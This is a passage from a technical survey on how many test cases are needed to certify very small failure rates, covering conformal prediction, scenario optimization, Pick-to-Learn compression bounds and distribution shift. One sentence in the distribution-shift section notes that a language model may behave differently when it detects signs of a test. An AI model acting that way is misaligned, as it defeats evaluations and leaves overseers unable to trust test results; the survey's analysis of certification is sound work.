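Most users choose *split* conformal prediction, which keeps the training cases and the calibration cases separate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it in four steps. The user identifies a rough measure of the trained model's uncertainty, defines a score based on it, computes a threshold from the calibration cases' scores, and uses the threshold to form prediction sets for new cases.

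Conformal prediction gives each possible answer a score, which should be high when the answer fits the case badly. If a network predicts how far from the centre of the pad a delivery drone will land, the score can be the gap between the predicted distance and the possible answer. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the network gives to the answer. The user scores the correct answer in each of the n calibration cases, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold to the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. With 19 calibration landings and ε = 0.1, the rank is 18, so the threshold is the second-largest error. If that error was 2 metres, the prediction set contains all distances within 2 metres of the predicted one.

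The proof works by ranking the new case's score together with the n calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. The set leaves out the correct answer only if the new score lands in one of the top ⌊(n+1)ε⌋ places, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the probability of leaving it out is at most ε.

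This argument doesn't depend on how good the network is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise. The sets are then random collections of answers, large enough to include the right one as often as required. A better network makes the sets smaller, but it doesn't reduce the number of calibration cases needed.

### When the set becomes infinite

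The rank ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉ is larger than n whenever ε is below 1/(n+1). No calibration score has that rank, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. The largest calibration score can't be used instead, because a new score has a 1/(n+1) chance of exceeding it, which is greater than ε, and the calibration set doesn't show by how much. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the resulting interval, from minus infinity to plus infinity, as "of no practical utility".

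At an error rate of ε, a finite prediction set requires at least 1/ε − 1 calibration cases: 999 for ε = 10⁻³, 9,999 for 10⁻⁴, 999,999 for 10⁻⁶ and almost a billion for 10⁻⁹. Angelopoulos and Bates advise that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, but their example has an error rate of 10%, and at ε = 10⁻⁴, 1,000 cases produce only infinite sets.

Just above the limit, the sets are finite but depend heavily on one calibration case. With 9,999 cases and ε = 10⁻⁴, the threshold for every later set is the largest calibration score, which comes from the worst prediction in the calibration set. If a classifier gave the correct class a probability of only 0.001 in one of those cases, every later set will include all classes with a probability of 0.001 or more. A different calibration set might give a very different threshold. Pasche and colleagues extrapolate the tail of the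 scores instead, which requires an assumption that ordinary conformal prediction does not need.

### The marginal guarantee and the actual violation rate

The guarantee described so far is marginal, meaning it averages over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) notes that people most often cite this guarantee to justify the method, although an unlucky calibration set may give poor coverage.

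Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much the actual violation probability V varies. Let the threshold be the l-th largest calibration score, so that l = ⌊(n+1)ε⌋ under the ordinary rule. V exceeds a value v when fewer than l of the n calibration scores fall in the top fraction v of the score distribution. If the scores vary continuously, the probability of that is

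P(V > v) = B(l−1; n, v),

where B is the binomial sum behind the holdout bound. In other words, V follows a Beta distribution with parameters l and n+1−l, whose mean is l/(n+1).

With n = 9,999 and ε = 10⁻⁴, l is 1 and the formula reduces to (1−v)ⁿ. The mean of V is exactly the target, 10⁻⁴. But the chance that V exceeds the target is (1−10⁻⁴)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds three times the target is 5%.

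Suppose 1,000 hospitals serve similar patients, and each calibrates the same diagnostic system on 9,999 cases of its own. Across all of them, about one diagnosis in 10,000 will leave out the correct disease. The rate will be higher than that at about 370 hospitals, and more than three times as high at about 50. The marginal guarantee is useful to a regulator who wants to limit the total number of errors. It is much less useful to an individual hospital, which has only one calibration set.

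The same variation matters little at larger error rates. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the actual error rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. The relative spread of V is roughly 1/√l, which is 10% in their example, where l = 100, and 100% when l = 1. Getting a 10% spread at ε = 10⁻⁴ requires about a million calibration cases.

### Confidence in one calibration set

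A calibration-conditional guarantee requires V to be at most ε with confidence 1−β. By Vovk's formula, a threshold meets this requirement if it is high enough that B(l−1; n, ε) is at most β. The highest finite threshold is the largest calibration score, for which the condition becomes (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ β. This is the same sample-size floor as before, which is 29,956 cases for ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05. The table compares the ordinary rule with this stricter one at these values of ε and β.

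| Calibration cases | Threshold, ordinary rule | Chance that V exceeds 10⁻⁴ | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 9,999 | largest score | 37% | infinite |
| 29,956 | 2nd largest | 20% | largest score |
| 99,999 | 10th largest | 46% | 5th largest |
| 999,999 | 100th largest | 49% | 84th largest |

Under the ordinary rule, collecting more data doesn't make V more likely to meet the target. The rule is designed for an average violation rate of ε, so with a large calibration set V exceeds ε about half the time, though the margin shrinks as the set grows. The chance of exceeding ε is lower at 29,956 cases only because of rounding. A user who wants confidence that V meets the target has to collect more data and also raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger.

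Simplified formulas can multiply the amount of data needed. One of Vovk's, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the error rate the user calibrated for. At β = 0.05, this term alone exceeds 10⁻⁴ until n reaches 150 million, which is 5,000 times the exact requirement.

With the exact formula, conformal prediction has an advantage over the holdout method because it can use the same 29,956 cases to choose a threshold and certify it. If a system with a fixed threshold fails a holdout test, the developer has to change the system and test it again on fresh cases. With conformal prediction, a poor network makes the prediction sets large, but the certificate is still valid.

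Full conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration, which requires more computation. It keeps the marginal guarantee, but *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that full conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for the particular sample in hand without stronger assumptions. A developer who needs that guarantee therefore has to hold some data back from training, which PAC-Bayes was meant to avoid.

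### Conformal prediction as a scenario program

Scenario optimization leads to the same formulas. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) treats each calibration score as a constraint, discards the r largest scores, and finds the smallest number t that is at least as large as all the rest. This t is the largest remaining score, which is the conformal threshold with l = r + 1. The program has one adjustable parameter and one support constraint (a sample whose removal would change the solution). Scenario theory then gives an average violation probability of (r+1)/(n+1) and the same Beta distribution that Vovk found.

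They also used conformal prediction to show that, for scenario programs with d adjustable parameters, exactly d support constraints and no discarded samples, the average violation probability is at most d/(n+1). Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extended the argument to discarded samples. Calafiore adds the new case to the n samples and solves the program again. If the new case violates the old design, it must be either one of the r discarded cases in the enlarged sample or one of the d that determine the design. It is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases, so the chance of a violation is at most (r+d)/(n+1). Calafiore acknowledges that the bound was already known and that the paper contributes a simpler explanation.

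For systems with several outputs, each with its own threshold, Calafiore also gives a joint guarantee, found by adding up the separate values of ε and of β. If ten outputs equally split a joint target of ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.05, each has to meet ε = 10⁻⁵ with β = 0.005. That takes about 530,000 cases, compared with 29,956 for a single output. Scoring each case by its worst output avoids this increase, but the same threshold then applies to all ten outputs.

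### Fixing the error level before counting violations

The user must choose the error level ε before seeing how many violations occur. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, overlooked this when they argued that the two methods were equivalent. They used a neural network to find states from which a vehicle could stay safe. To check the result, they sampled n of these states, simulated each one and counted k violations. In their conformal proof, they set ε to (k+1)/(n+1).

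Dietrich and colleagues identify this as a mistake, because k is random and a conformal guarantee applies only to an error level fixed in advance. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the same objection to the scenario half of the argument, where the number of discarded samples must also be fixed in advance. However, Lin and Bansal's formula is identical to the holdout bound, which allows k to be random. Their certificate is therefore valid for any set of states chosen before sampling, even though their proof is invalid.

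Dietrich and colleagues repair the conformal argument by making it hold for all n+1 possible values of k at once, which leaves each value only β/(n+1) of the permitted error. They used their chaotic oscillator to measure the effect of this correction with β = 10⁻⁹.

| Fresh trajectories | Holdout bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is 24% looser with the smaller sample and 15% looser with the larger one. The gap is wider at ordinary confidence levels. With this correction, certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05 would take about 149,000 cases with no errors, five times the minimum. A sharper proof might narrow the gap, since the correction ignores the heavy overlap among the n+1 statements.

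A user who fixes ε in advance needs no correction. But a developer who tries several values of ε and reports the strictest one that still gives usable prediction sets has used the data to choose ε. The developer can keep the guarantee by dividing β among all the values tried.

Conformal prediction can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, Dietrich and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and used 1,047 trajectories. Their original region already contained more than 95% of new trajectories, so the conformal method shrank it to bring the violation rate close to the target. The region lost 3.2 units of volume, compared with 0.2 under a scenario program with the same ε and β. A smaller region is more informative, but an engineer whose system is already safer than the target may prefer a holdout test, which leaves the region unchanged.

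### Why no method can cover every input

Marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees both average over new cases, so all the violations may fall on the same kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which the prediction sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%, which gives an overall error rate of exactly 10%. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a drone's landing predictions could be wrong every time there is freezing fog, as long as no more than one landing in 10,000 happens in those conditions.

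A stronger guarantee would limit the violation probability to ε for each input. Vovk proved that no method can provide this for every distribution without giving trivial prediction sets, unless the same input has a positive chance of occurring again. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a similar result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

The reasoning is like that behind the sample-size floor. Around any input there is a region so small that the sample will almost certainly contain no case from it. Changing the correct answers in that region would almost certainly leave the sample the same, so the prediction set has to include nearly every possible answer. For numerical predictions, Vovk showed that the set has infinite length with probability at least 1−ε. For a classifier, the set contains on average at least a fraction 1−ε of all the classes. At ε = 10⁻⁴, that is an average of at least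 999.9 classes out of 1,000.

The result doesn't apply if the user assumes something about the distribution. If the correct answers change smoothly from one input to the next, nearby cases provide information about inputs that the sample missed. Under conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the right coverage for every input as n grows, but for a finite sample it guarantees coverage only on average over each region of a partition.

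### The cost of covering subgroups

A user might settle for a violation rate of at most ε in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ρ of the population. Keeping the overall violation rate at or below ερ achieves this, even if all the violations fall inside one such subgroup. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can do essentially better when inputs vary continuously. Doing better is hard because the guarantee must cover subgroups that nobody has named in advance, including one made up mostly of the inputs on which the system fails.

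To keep violations below 10⁻⁴ in every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of cases, the user has to calibrate for an overall rate of 10⁻⁶. The minimum number of calibration cases for a finite prediction set rises from 9,999 to 999,999, and the number needed for 95% confidence rises from 29,956 to about 3 million.

Restricting the guarantee to simpler subgroups can help. Barber and colleagues measured the complexity of a collection of subgroups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can divide in every possible way. If each group contains all inputs within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input features. When the VC dimension is small compared with ρn, a modified conformal method gives nearly the best possible sets of its kind. When it is at least 2n + 2, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is no better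 than the easy solution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so groups of images that lie close together in pixel space are too complex if there are fewer than about 75,000 cases.

The usual compromise is to name a few subgroups in advance and calibrate each one separately. Vovk proposes this, as do Lei and Wasserman. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists it among several partial ways around the impossibility result, along with guarantees that weight cases by chosen functions of the input. Because each group needs its own calibration set, certifying an error rate of 10⁻⁴ for 100 groups with a joint confidence of 95% takes about 76,000 cases per group, or 7.6 million in total.

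The same applies when the groups are defined by the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a cancer classifier that should be reliable both for patients with cancer and for those without. For a safety filter, the aim might be to miss no more than one harmful request in 10,000. Certifying this with 95% confidence takes 29,956 harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the developer has to collect and label about 30 million requests to find that many. The developer could gather harmful requests directly, but the guarantee would then hold only if those requests followed the same distribution as the harmful requests real users send.

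## Scenario optimization and sample compression

Conformal prediction sets a single threshold, but most designs have more than one parameter to choose. A drone's landing controller may have ten adjustable gains, and a neural controller may have a million weights. Scenario optimization gives a similar guarantee for designs with many parameters. The number of cases it needs grows with the number of parameters, and much of the later work tries to replace the parameter count with a smaller quantity.

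### What a scenario program guarantees

Suppose the designer wants the landing controller to use as little energy as possible. Each of n sampled landings adds a constraint that the drone must touch down on the pad, and the solver finds the parameter values that minimize energy use while satisfying every constraint.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a convex program with d adjustable parameters,

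P(V > ε) ≤ B(d−1; n, ε),

where B is the binomial sum from the holdout bound. The designer picks n large enough to bring the right-hand side down to β. A design with d parameters that satisfies all its scenarios therefore gets the same certificate as a finished system that fails d−1 times in n fresh tests. With one parameter, the condition is the sample-size floor.

One example uses 1,650 random points in the plane and the thinnest strip that contains them all. The strip has three parameters (its slope, height and width), and the theorem gives a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that it contains at least 99% of the distribution. An earlier bound, (n choose d)(1−ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, gives an upper limit of 48.4 on the probability that the strip contains less than that, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The earlier bound also requires more cases than the theorem, and the ratio grows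 as ε shrinks. For ten parameters and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires 8,675 cases at ε = 10⁻², compared with 2,942 for the theorem. At ε = 10⁻³, it requires about 113,000, compared with 29,513.

The proof starts with problems in which exactly d scenarios determine the solution. A design computed from any d scenarios solves the full problem only if the other n−d scenarios all satisfy it. This happens with probability (1−V)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, where V is the probability that a new scenario violates the design. Exactly one of the (n choose d) possible groups determines the solution, and each is equally likely to be that group, so the average of (1−V)ⁿ⁻ᵈ must equal 1/(n choose d) for every n. The only distribution that meets all these conditions is P(V ≤ v) = vᵈ for a design computed from d scenarios, and the binomial formula follows by integration. The formula is exact for these problems, whatever the distribution of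 the scenarios. For other convex problems, the probability of exceeding a given violation level is no higher than the formula gives.

### How the sample grows with the number of parameters

Many papers use a simpler rule,

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which comes from applying a Chernoff bound to the binomial sum. This is the formula behind the 7,992 cases that Choi and colleagues quote, where the exact condition requires 2,995. A computer solves the exact condition in a moment, so a designer has no reason to accept the loss.

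The number of cases needed depends far more on the number of parameters than on the choice of formula. The table gives the number of cases for ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Parameters d | Exact condition | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138,000 | 296,000 |
| 10 | 327,000 | 476,000 |
| 100 | 1.55 million | 2.28 million |
| 1,000 | 11.6 million | 20.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 20 billion |

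When d is large, the exact condition requires about d/ε cases and the explicit rule requires about twice as many. Each extra parameter therefore adds at least 1/ε cases to the requirement, and 1/ε is also the number that one unit of KL divergence adds in a PAC-Bayes bound.

Each scenario also adds a constraint for the solver to handle. Choi and colleagues consider the resulting programs too demanding for controllers that must re-optimise in real time on limited hardware, so they reduce the number of scenarios by making assumptions about the tail of the distribution. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) shows that the bounds improve when a constraint leaves some directions of the design space unrestricted, because the problem then has a smaller effective dimension.

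### Why the theorem does not cover network training

The theorem assumes that every constraint is convex, meaning that if two designs satisfy it, so does every design on the straight line between them. Constraints on a neural network's weights generally don't have this property. One network may steer the drone around a mast to the left and another to the right, and a network with the average of their weights may steer it into the mast.

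In a convex program with d parameters, at most d scenarios are support constraints, meaning that removing one would change the solution. In a non-convex program, even a design with few parameters can depend on a large share of the scenarios. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so 10 billion cases would not provide a guarantee for a network with a million parameters, even if somebody could collect that many.

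### Discarding scenarios

A few highly unusual landings can force the controller to use far more energy on all the others. The designer may prefer to drop these scenarios and accept that the design will violate their constraints. Doing so loosens the safety bound, because the designer chooses which scenarios to drop after seeing the data.

O'Sullivan and colleagues restate a result for removing scenarios in batches. The designer solves the program, removes the d support constraints, solves it again, and continues until r scenarios are gone. For problems in which d scenarios always determine the solution, the bound becomes B(r+d−1; n, ε), so each discarded scenario loosens the bound as much as an extra parameter would. Discarding scenarios can improve the design, but it never reduces the number of cases needed. With ten parameters, ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, dropping ten scenarios raises the requirement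 from 327,000 cases to about 488,000.

### Counting support constraints after solving

A program with a thousand parameters may turn out to have only ten support constraints. Campi and Garatti's 2018 "wait and judge" bound takes advantage of this. The designer solves the program, counts the support constraints, s, and only then calculates the certified rate.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give an equation that covers this case. It can be rearranged as

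nε · b(s; n, ε) = β · (1 − B(s; n, ε)),

where b(s; n, ε) is the binomial probability of exactly s violations. The certified rate is the value of ε that solves it. With a thousand parameters, certifying 10⁻⁴ at β = 10⁻⁶ takes 11.6 million cases under the original theorem. If the designer finds ten support constraints, about 390,000 are enough. Knowing in advance that there could be no more than ten would have brought this down to 327,000, so waiting costs about 19%. The larger drawback is that the designer has to choose n before knowing s and may find that the sample was too small.

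Counting support constraints exactly can require solving the program again without each candidate. It is quicker to count the active constraints, which the solution satisfies with equality. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes that every support constraint in a convex program is active, but some active constraints may not be support constraints. The quicker count may therefore overestimate the number of support constraints, which would make the certificate looser but still valid.

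### From support constraints to compression sets

Without convexity, the designer can still look for a small subset of the scenarios that gives the same design as the full sample. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi built a non-convex scenario theory on this idea. Learning theorists had worked on it since 1986, when Littlestone and Warmuth studied algorithms whose output can be rebuilt from part of the training data, called the *compression set*. For a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, the compression set consists of the few cases nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

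If the designer had chosen a subset of c cases before seeing the data, the other n−c would have been an ordinary holdout test of the design computed from that subset. Because the designer chooses the subset after seeing the data, the bound has to allow for all (n choose c) subsets of size c, which makes it much looser. If 71 cases out of a million determine the design and the rest show no violations, the certified violation rate at β = 0.05 is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a million fresh tests with no violations.

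Many algorithms also have a property called *preference*, or stability, that removes most of this penalty. An algorithm has this property if deleting cases outside the compression set never changes which cases it selects. Campi and Garatti showed in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) that preference alone is enough for a wait-and-judge upper bound. The equation above then applies with c in place of s, and for the 71 cases out of a million it gives a certified bound of 10⁻⁴.

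Strictly, the equation bounds the probability that a new case would change the compression set. It also bounds the violation probability if every violation would change the set. Scenario programs meet this condition automatically, because adding a scenario that the current design violates would force the solver to find another design.

### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary network training has no small compression set, because every training case nudges the weights. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti introduced Pick-to-Learn in 2023 to give any learning algorithm one. It wraps a loop around the existing training method:

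1. Start with an initial network and an empty training set T.
2. Run the network on all the cases outside T.
3. If it handles all of them correctly, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the case it handles worst into T, train the network on T, and return to step 2.

The final T is the compression set. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) describes a stopping rule for classifiers that requires the network to give the correct class a probability above one half in every case outside T.

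The loop has the preference property by construction. Each case it picked was the worst of all the remaining cases, so it would still be the worst if cases outside T were deleted, and the loop would make the same picks. The proof does not depend on how the network learns, how many weights it has or whether the optimiser found the best solution. The certified rate depends only on n, β and the size of T.

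Perfect performance on the remaining cases may be impossible or may require a very large T. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the user stop early. If the network still fails on k of the cases outside T, the same equation holds with c + k in place of c, so an unhandled failure loosens the bound exactly as much as a picked case. The user can also run the loop to the end, compare the bounds at every stage and keep the best one. The chance of a false certificate is then at most nβ, so the user has to start with a much smaller β. This loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on β only through its logarithm.

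Training time is a more practical obstacle. A compression set of 1,000 cases requires 1,000 rounds of training, each followed by a check of all the remaining data. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest starting each round from the previous round's network, or adding several cases at a time, which gives a similar guarantee.

Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn on image and text classifiers, including the language model DistilBERT, and derived bounds for losses other than right-or-wrong error. Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, extended Pick-to-Learn to networks that learn ten image tasks in sequence. The bounds in both papers include an (n choose c) term to account for every possible subset. This term makes the bounds looser for very small rates, but they hold for all compression sets at once. Comeau and colleagues use this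 property to select the stage with the lowest bound without further correction.

### Results on control problems

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes on a simple control task. The controller had two parameters, each limited to 100 values, and a run counted as a violation when its cost exceeded a fixed limit. The table gives averages over 10,000 repetitions with 128 training cases and β = 0.01.

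| Method | Certified rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 35.3% | 17.9% |

Pick-to-Learn produced a slightly better controller and a tighter certificate than PAC-Bayes. The paper attributes this to PAC-Bayes using its conservative bound to choose the controller, whereas Pick-to-Learn chooses from the data and calculates the bound afterwards. The PAC-Bayes version had a uniform prior over all 10,000 controllers, and a better-informed prior might have narrowed the gap.

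Neither certificate is close to the actual violation rate. A holdout test on 128 additional cases, with violations at Pick-to-Learn's actual rate, would certify an upper bound of about 25%. The sample is also far too small for a demanding target. Pick-to-Learn used one case to initialise the controller, and even if the compression set had been empty, the other 127 cases would have certified a bound no lower than about 5%.

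A second experiment estimated where an oscillator could be after 100 units of time. With 2,000 trajectories and β = 0.01, Pick-to-Learn's certified upper bound on the probability that a new trajectory would end outside its region averaged 3.4%. Paccagnan and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction to the same bound or the next weaker one available, required a holdout test to match or beat that bound, and let each method use the best of nine ways to split the data. Pick-to-Learn's region was still more than 10% smaller than the conformal one, because it used nearly all the trajectories to shape the region. The equation implies that it picked about 36 of the 1,800 trajectories left after initialisation.

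In a third task, a drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. From 50 recorded wind patterns, Pick-to-Learn certified a success rate of more than 64% on average. A standard method, which first builds a set of models that should contain the true system, certified 38%. Pick-to-Learn used the same kind of model to design the controller, but its guarantee did not depend on the model, so the model could be less conservative.

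The last set of experiments shows that making a robust-control problem convex can lead to worse controllers. Engineers often do this by requiring a single stability proof to cover all the sampled systems. On two systems from a public library, including a helicopter model, this approach gave worse controllers as the uncertainty grew and eventually found none that satisfied the requirement. Pick-to-Learn, used with a non-convex solver that may not reach the best solution, continued to produce good controllers.

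### An approximate version for reachable sets

Step 2 of Pick-to-Learn requires the correct result for every case, which is a problem when each result needs a simulation or a physical test. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a racing drone that has to overtake another and reach a gate safely. A learned model predicts which starting states the drone will succeed from, and checking one state means simulating the race.

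This version of Pick-to-Learn estimates where the model is likely to be wrong, such as near the boundary between success and failure, and simulates only the states it picks using that estimate. It corrects the estimate by applying conformal prediction to about 100 separately simulated states. The final bound is the Pick-to-Learn rate plus an allowance for errors in the estimate.

The allowance makes up most of the total bound. In the experiments that varied two dimensions of the drones' state, it was 8 percentage points of a total of about 10%. It was 15 points of about 17% with three dimensions, and 20 points of about 21% with four. Scenario methods by Lin and Bansal reached bounds as low as 0.3% on the same problem, using more simulations. Those bounds cover only unsafe states wrongly labelled safe, while the new bound also covers safe states wrongly labelled unsafe. The new method also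 gave a better balance between the two kinds of error in the final set.

The conformal step requires calibration states that are independent of the model under test, but Deglurkar and colleagues reused one calibration set throughout to save simulations. This weakens the guarantee because the loop usually stops only once the model makes no errors on that set. They argue that the dependence is weak because the model never trains on those states, but using them to decide when to stop is still a form of selection. The method would also lose its main advantage at a target of 10⁻⁴, because bringing the allowance down to that level at β = 0.1 would take about 23,000 simulated calibration states.

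### What the tightness proof settles

In September 2026, Paccagnan and Tirlea proved that the bound for algorithms with the preference property is tight. For any n and β, they constructed an algorithm for which the bound fails with probability as close to β as desired.

The construction draws n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The algorithm sorts them and keeps the smallest if it lies below a first threshold, the next if it lies below a second, and so on until one fails. Each threshold is slightly above the certified rate for the number of cases kept so far. A new number changes the selection only if it falls below the current threshold, so the true chance of a change is slightly higher than the certified rate unless the algorithm keeps all n numbers. With these thresholds, it keeps them all with probability close to 1−β.

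The same construction shows that nobody can lower the certified rate at one compression-set size without raising it at another, as long as the rate rises with the size. The bound may still be loose for a particular network, because it limits the chance that a new case would change the compression set. A case that would have been picked early in training may cause no failure once training ends.

A month later, Garatti and Campi (2026) qualified the result in *Learning by Compression*. They proved that for β below one half, any valid bound that depends on the data only through c + k must be at least (c + k)/n. The existing curve's largest margin above this minimum shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), and they proved that another bound achieves 1/√n for all values of c + k. This doesn't contradict the tightness proof, because the new bound can be lower at some values of c + k and higher at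 others.

Removing the logarithm does not help with very small targets. A single margin for every value of c + k must be wide enough for an event with probability 1/2, which means a margin of about 0.8/√n at β = 0.05. Getting that below 10⁻⁴ would require nearly 70 million cases. The existing curve has a much smaller margin when c + k is small, and a target of 10⁻⁴ can be certified only in that case.

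### The compression set that a target of 10⁻⁴ allows

Since no valid bound can be below (c + k)/n, a target of 10⁻⁴ allows at most one picked or failed case in 10,000. The margin lowers this limit further. The table gives the largest c + k for which the existing bound certifies 10⁻⁴.

| Cases n | Limit from (c + k)/n | Largest at β = 0.05 | Largest at β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 2 | no certificate |
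| 1 million | 100 | 71 | 49 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 896 | 824 |

With 10 million cases and β = 0.05, a network would have to learn the task from at most 896 of them and then handle the other 9,999,104 without failing. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, even one picked image would be too many. The oscillator experiment picked about one trajectory in 50, 200 times the share this target allows.

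Starting from a network trained on other data would reduce the number of picks, much as a data-dependent prior reduces the KL divergence in PAC-Bayes. If the initial network is good enough to need no picks, Pick-to-Learn becomes a holdout test with a looser bound. Certifying 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.05 then takes about 45,000 cases, compared with 29,956 for the holdout bound.

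## Distribution shift, long horizons and labelling errors

All the sample sizes so far assume that test cases come from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that the tester labels every outcome correctly. If either assumption fails, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For systems that act over many steps, a common way of combining single-step guarantees needs far more data than the task requires.

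### How a small shift overwhelms a small target

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is an event, so if the test and deployment distributions are a distance t apart, a violation probability of V in tests can be as high as V + t in deployment. Suppose one real drone landing in a thousand happens in freezing fog, which never occurred in the tests. The distance is then 10⁻³. If the drone always misses the pad in fog, about one landing in a thousand will fail, even if the tests certified a failure probability of one in a million. More test landings without fog would not change the deployment failure rate.

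Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a similar result for conformal prediction. With independent cases, the probability that the prediction set leaves out the correct answer is at most

ε + (2/(n+1)) Σᵢ tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. The factor of two arises because the proof swaps the new case with each calibration case, which changes two places in the sequence. If all the calibration cases share one distribution, the simpler argument above gives ε + t. The distances can also refer to the prediction errors alone, which may shift much less than the raw data. If autumn changes the colour of the trees around the pad but not the landing errors, the guarantee is unaffected.

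Gradual drift is also a problem when the target violation rate ε is small. Barber and colleagues give older cases less weight, multiplying the weight by a constant ρ for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most δ per step, the drift adds at most 2δ/(1−ρ) to the violation rate. The prediction set is finite only if 1−ρ is at most ε, because otherwise too few cases carry significant weight. So δ must be at most ε²/2 to keep the added term below ε. This limit is 0.005 per step at ε = 0.1 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 10⁻⁴.

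Large shifts can make a guarantee fail completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested language models that were calibrated to classify network traffic and then run on traffic from a different dataset. In all 12 combinations tested, every prediction set left out the correct answer, although the models' top answer was still right up to 78% of the time. An operator would have noticed the problem because at least 96% of the sets were empty, but a shift of one case in a thousand gives no such warning.

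A language model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which weakens the assumption that tests resemble deployment.

### When a shift only multiplies the rate

The result is much better if we instead assume that no kind of case is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing. The *density ratio* is then at most B, so a violation probability of V in testing can rise to at most BV in deployment. To certify a violation probability of ε in deployment, a tester has to certify ε/B in testing, which takes about B times as many cases.

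| Rate certified in testing | Limit after a total variation shift of 10⁻³ | Limit with a density ratio of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their additive bound can be poor when the target error rate ε is extremely low, and they offer a multiplicative alternative for independent cases. If a fraction c of the calibration data comes from any other source and the rest from the deployment distribution, the error rate is at most ε/(1−c). If half the calibration cases are irrelevant, for example, the error rate is at most 2ε.

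If the deployment data include a kind of landing that is absent from the test data, the density ratio is infinite, however rare that kind is. Extra landings in the test data, such as those with an obsolete camera, are less of a problem. They waste some effort, but the test data still cover the landings that matter.

Data alone cannot easily rule out deployment cases of a kind missing from the tests. To show with 95% confidence that such cases make up fewer than one in a million, the tester would need about three million deployment cases and a perfect way to recognise the new kind. A limit on the density ratio therefore usually has to come from knowledge of how the cases arise. A tester who knows the ratio for every case can correct for the shift with weighted conformal prediction.

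### The cost of designing for shift

A designer who expects some shift can require the system to meet its target under every distribution in an *ambiguity set*, a collection of distributions close to the estimated one. Deo and Murthy calculated how much this requirement adds to the cost of a design as the allowed failure probability, ε, approaches zero. In their example, the designer wants five factories to meet all demand from 50 distribution centres with probability 1−ε.

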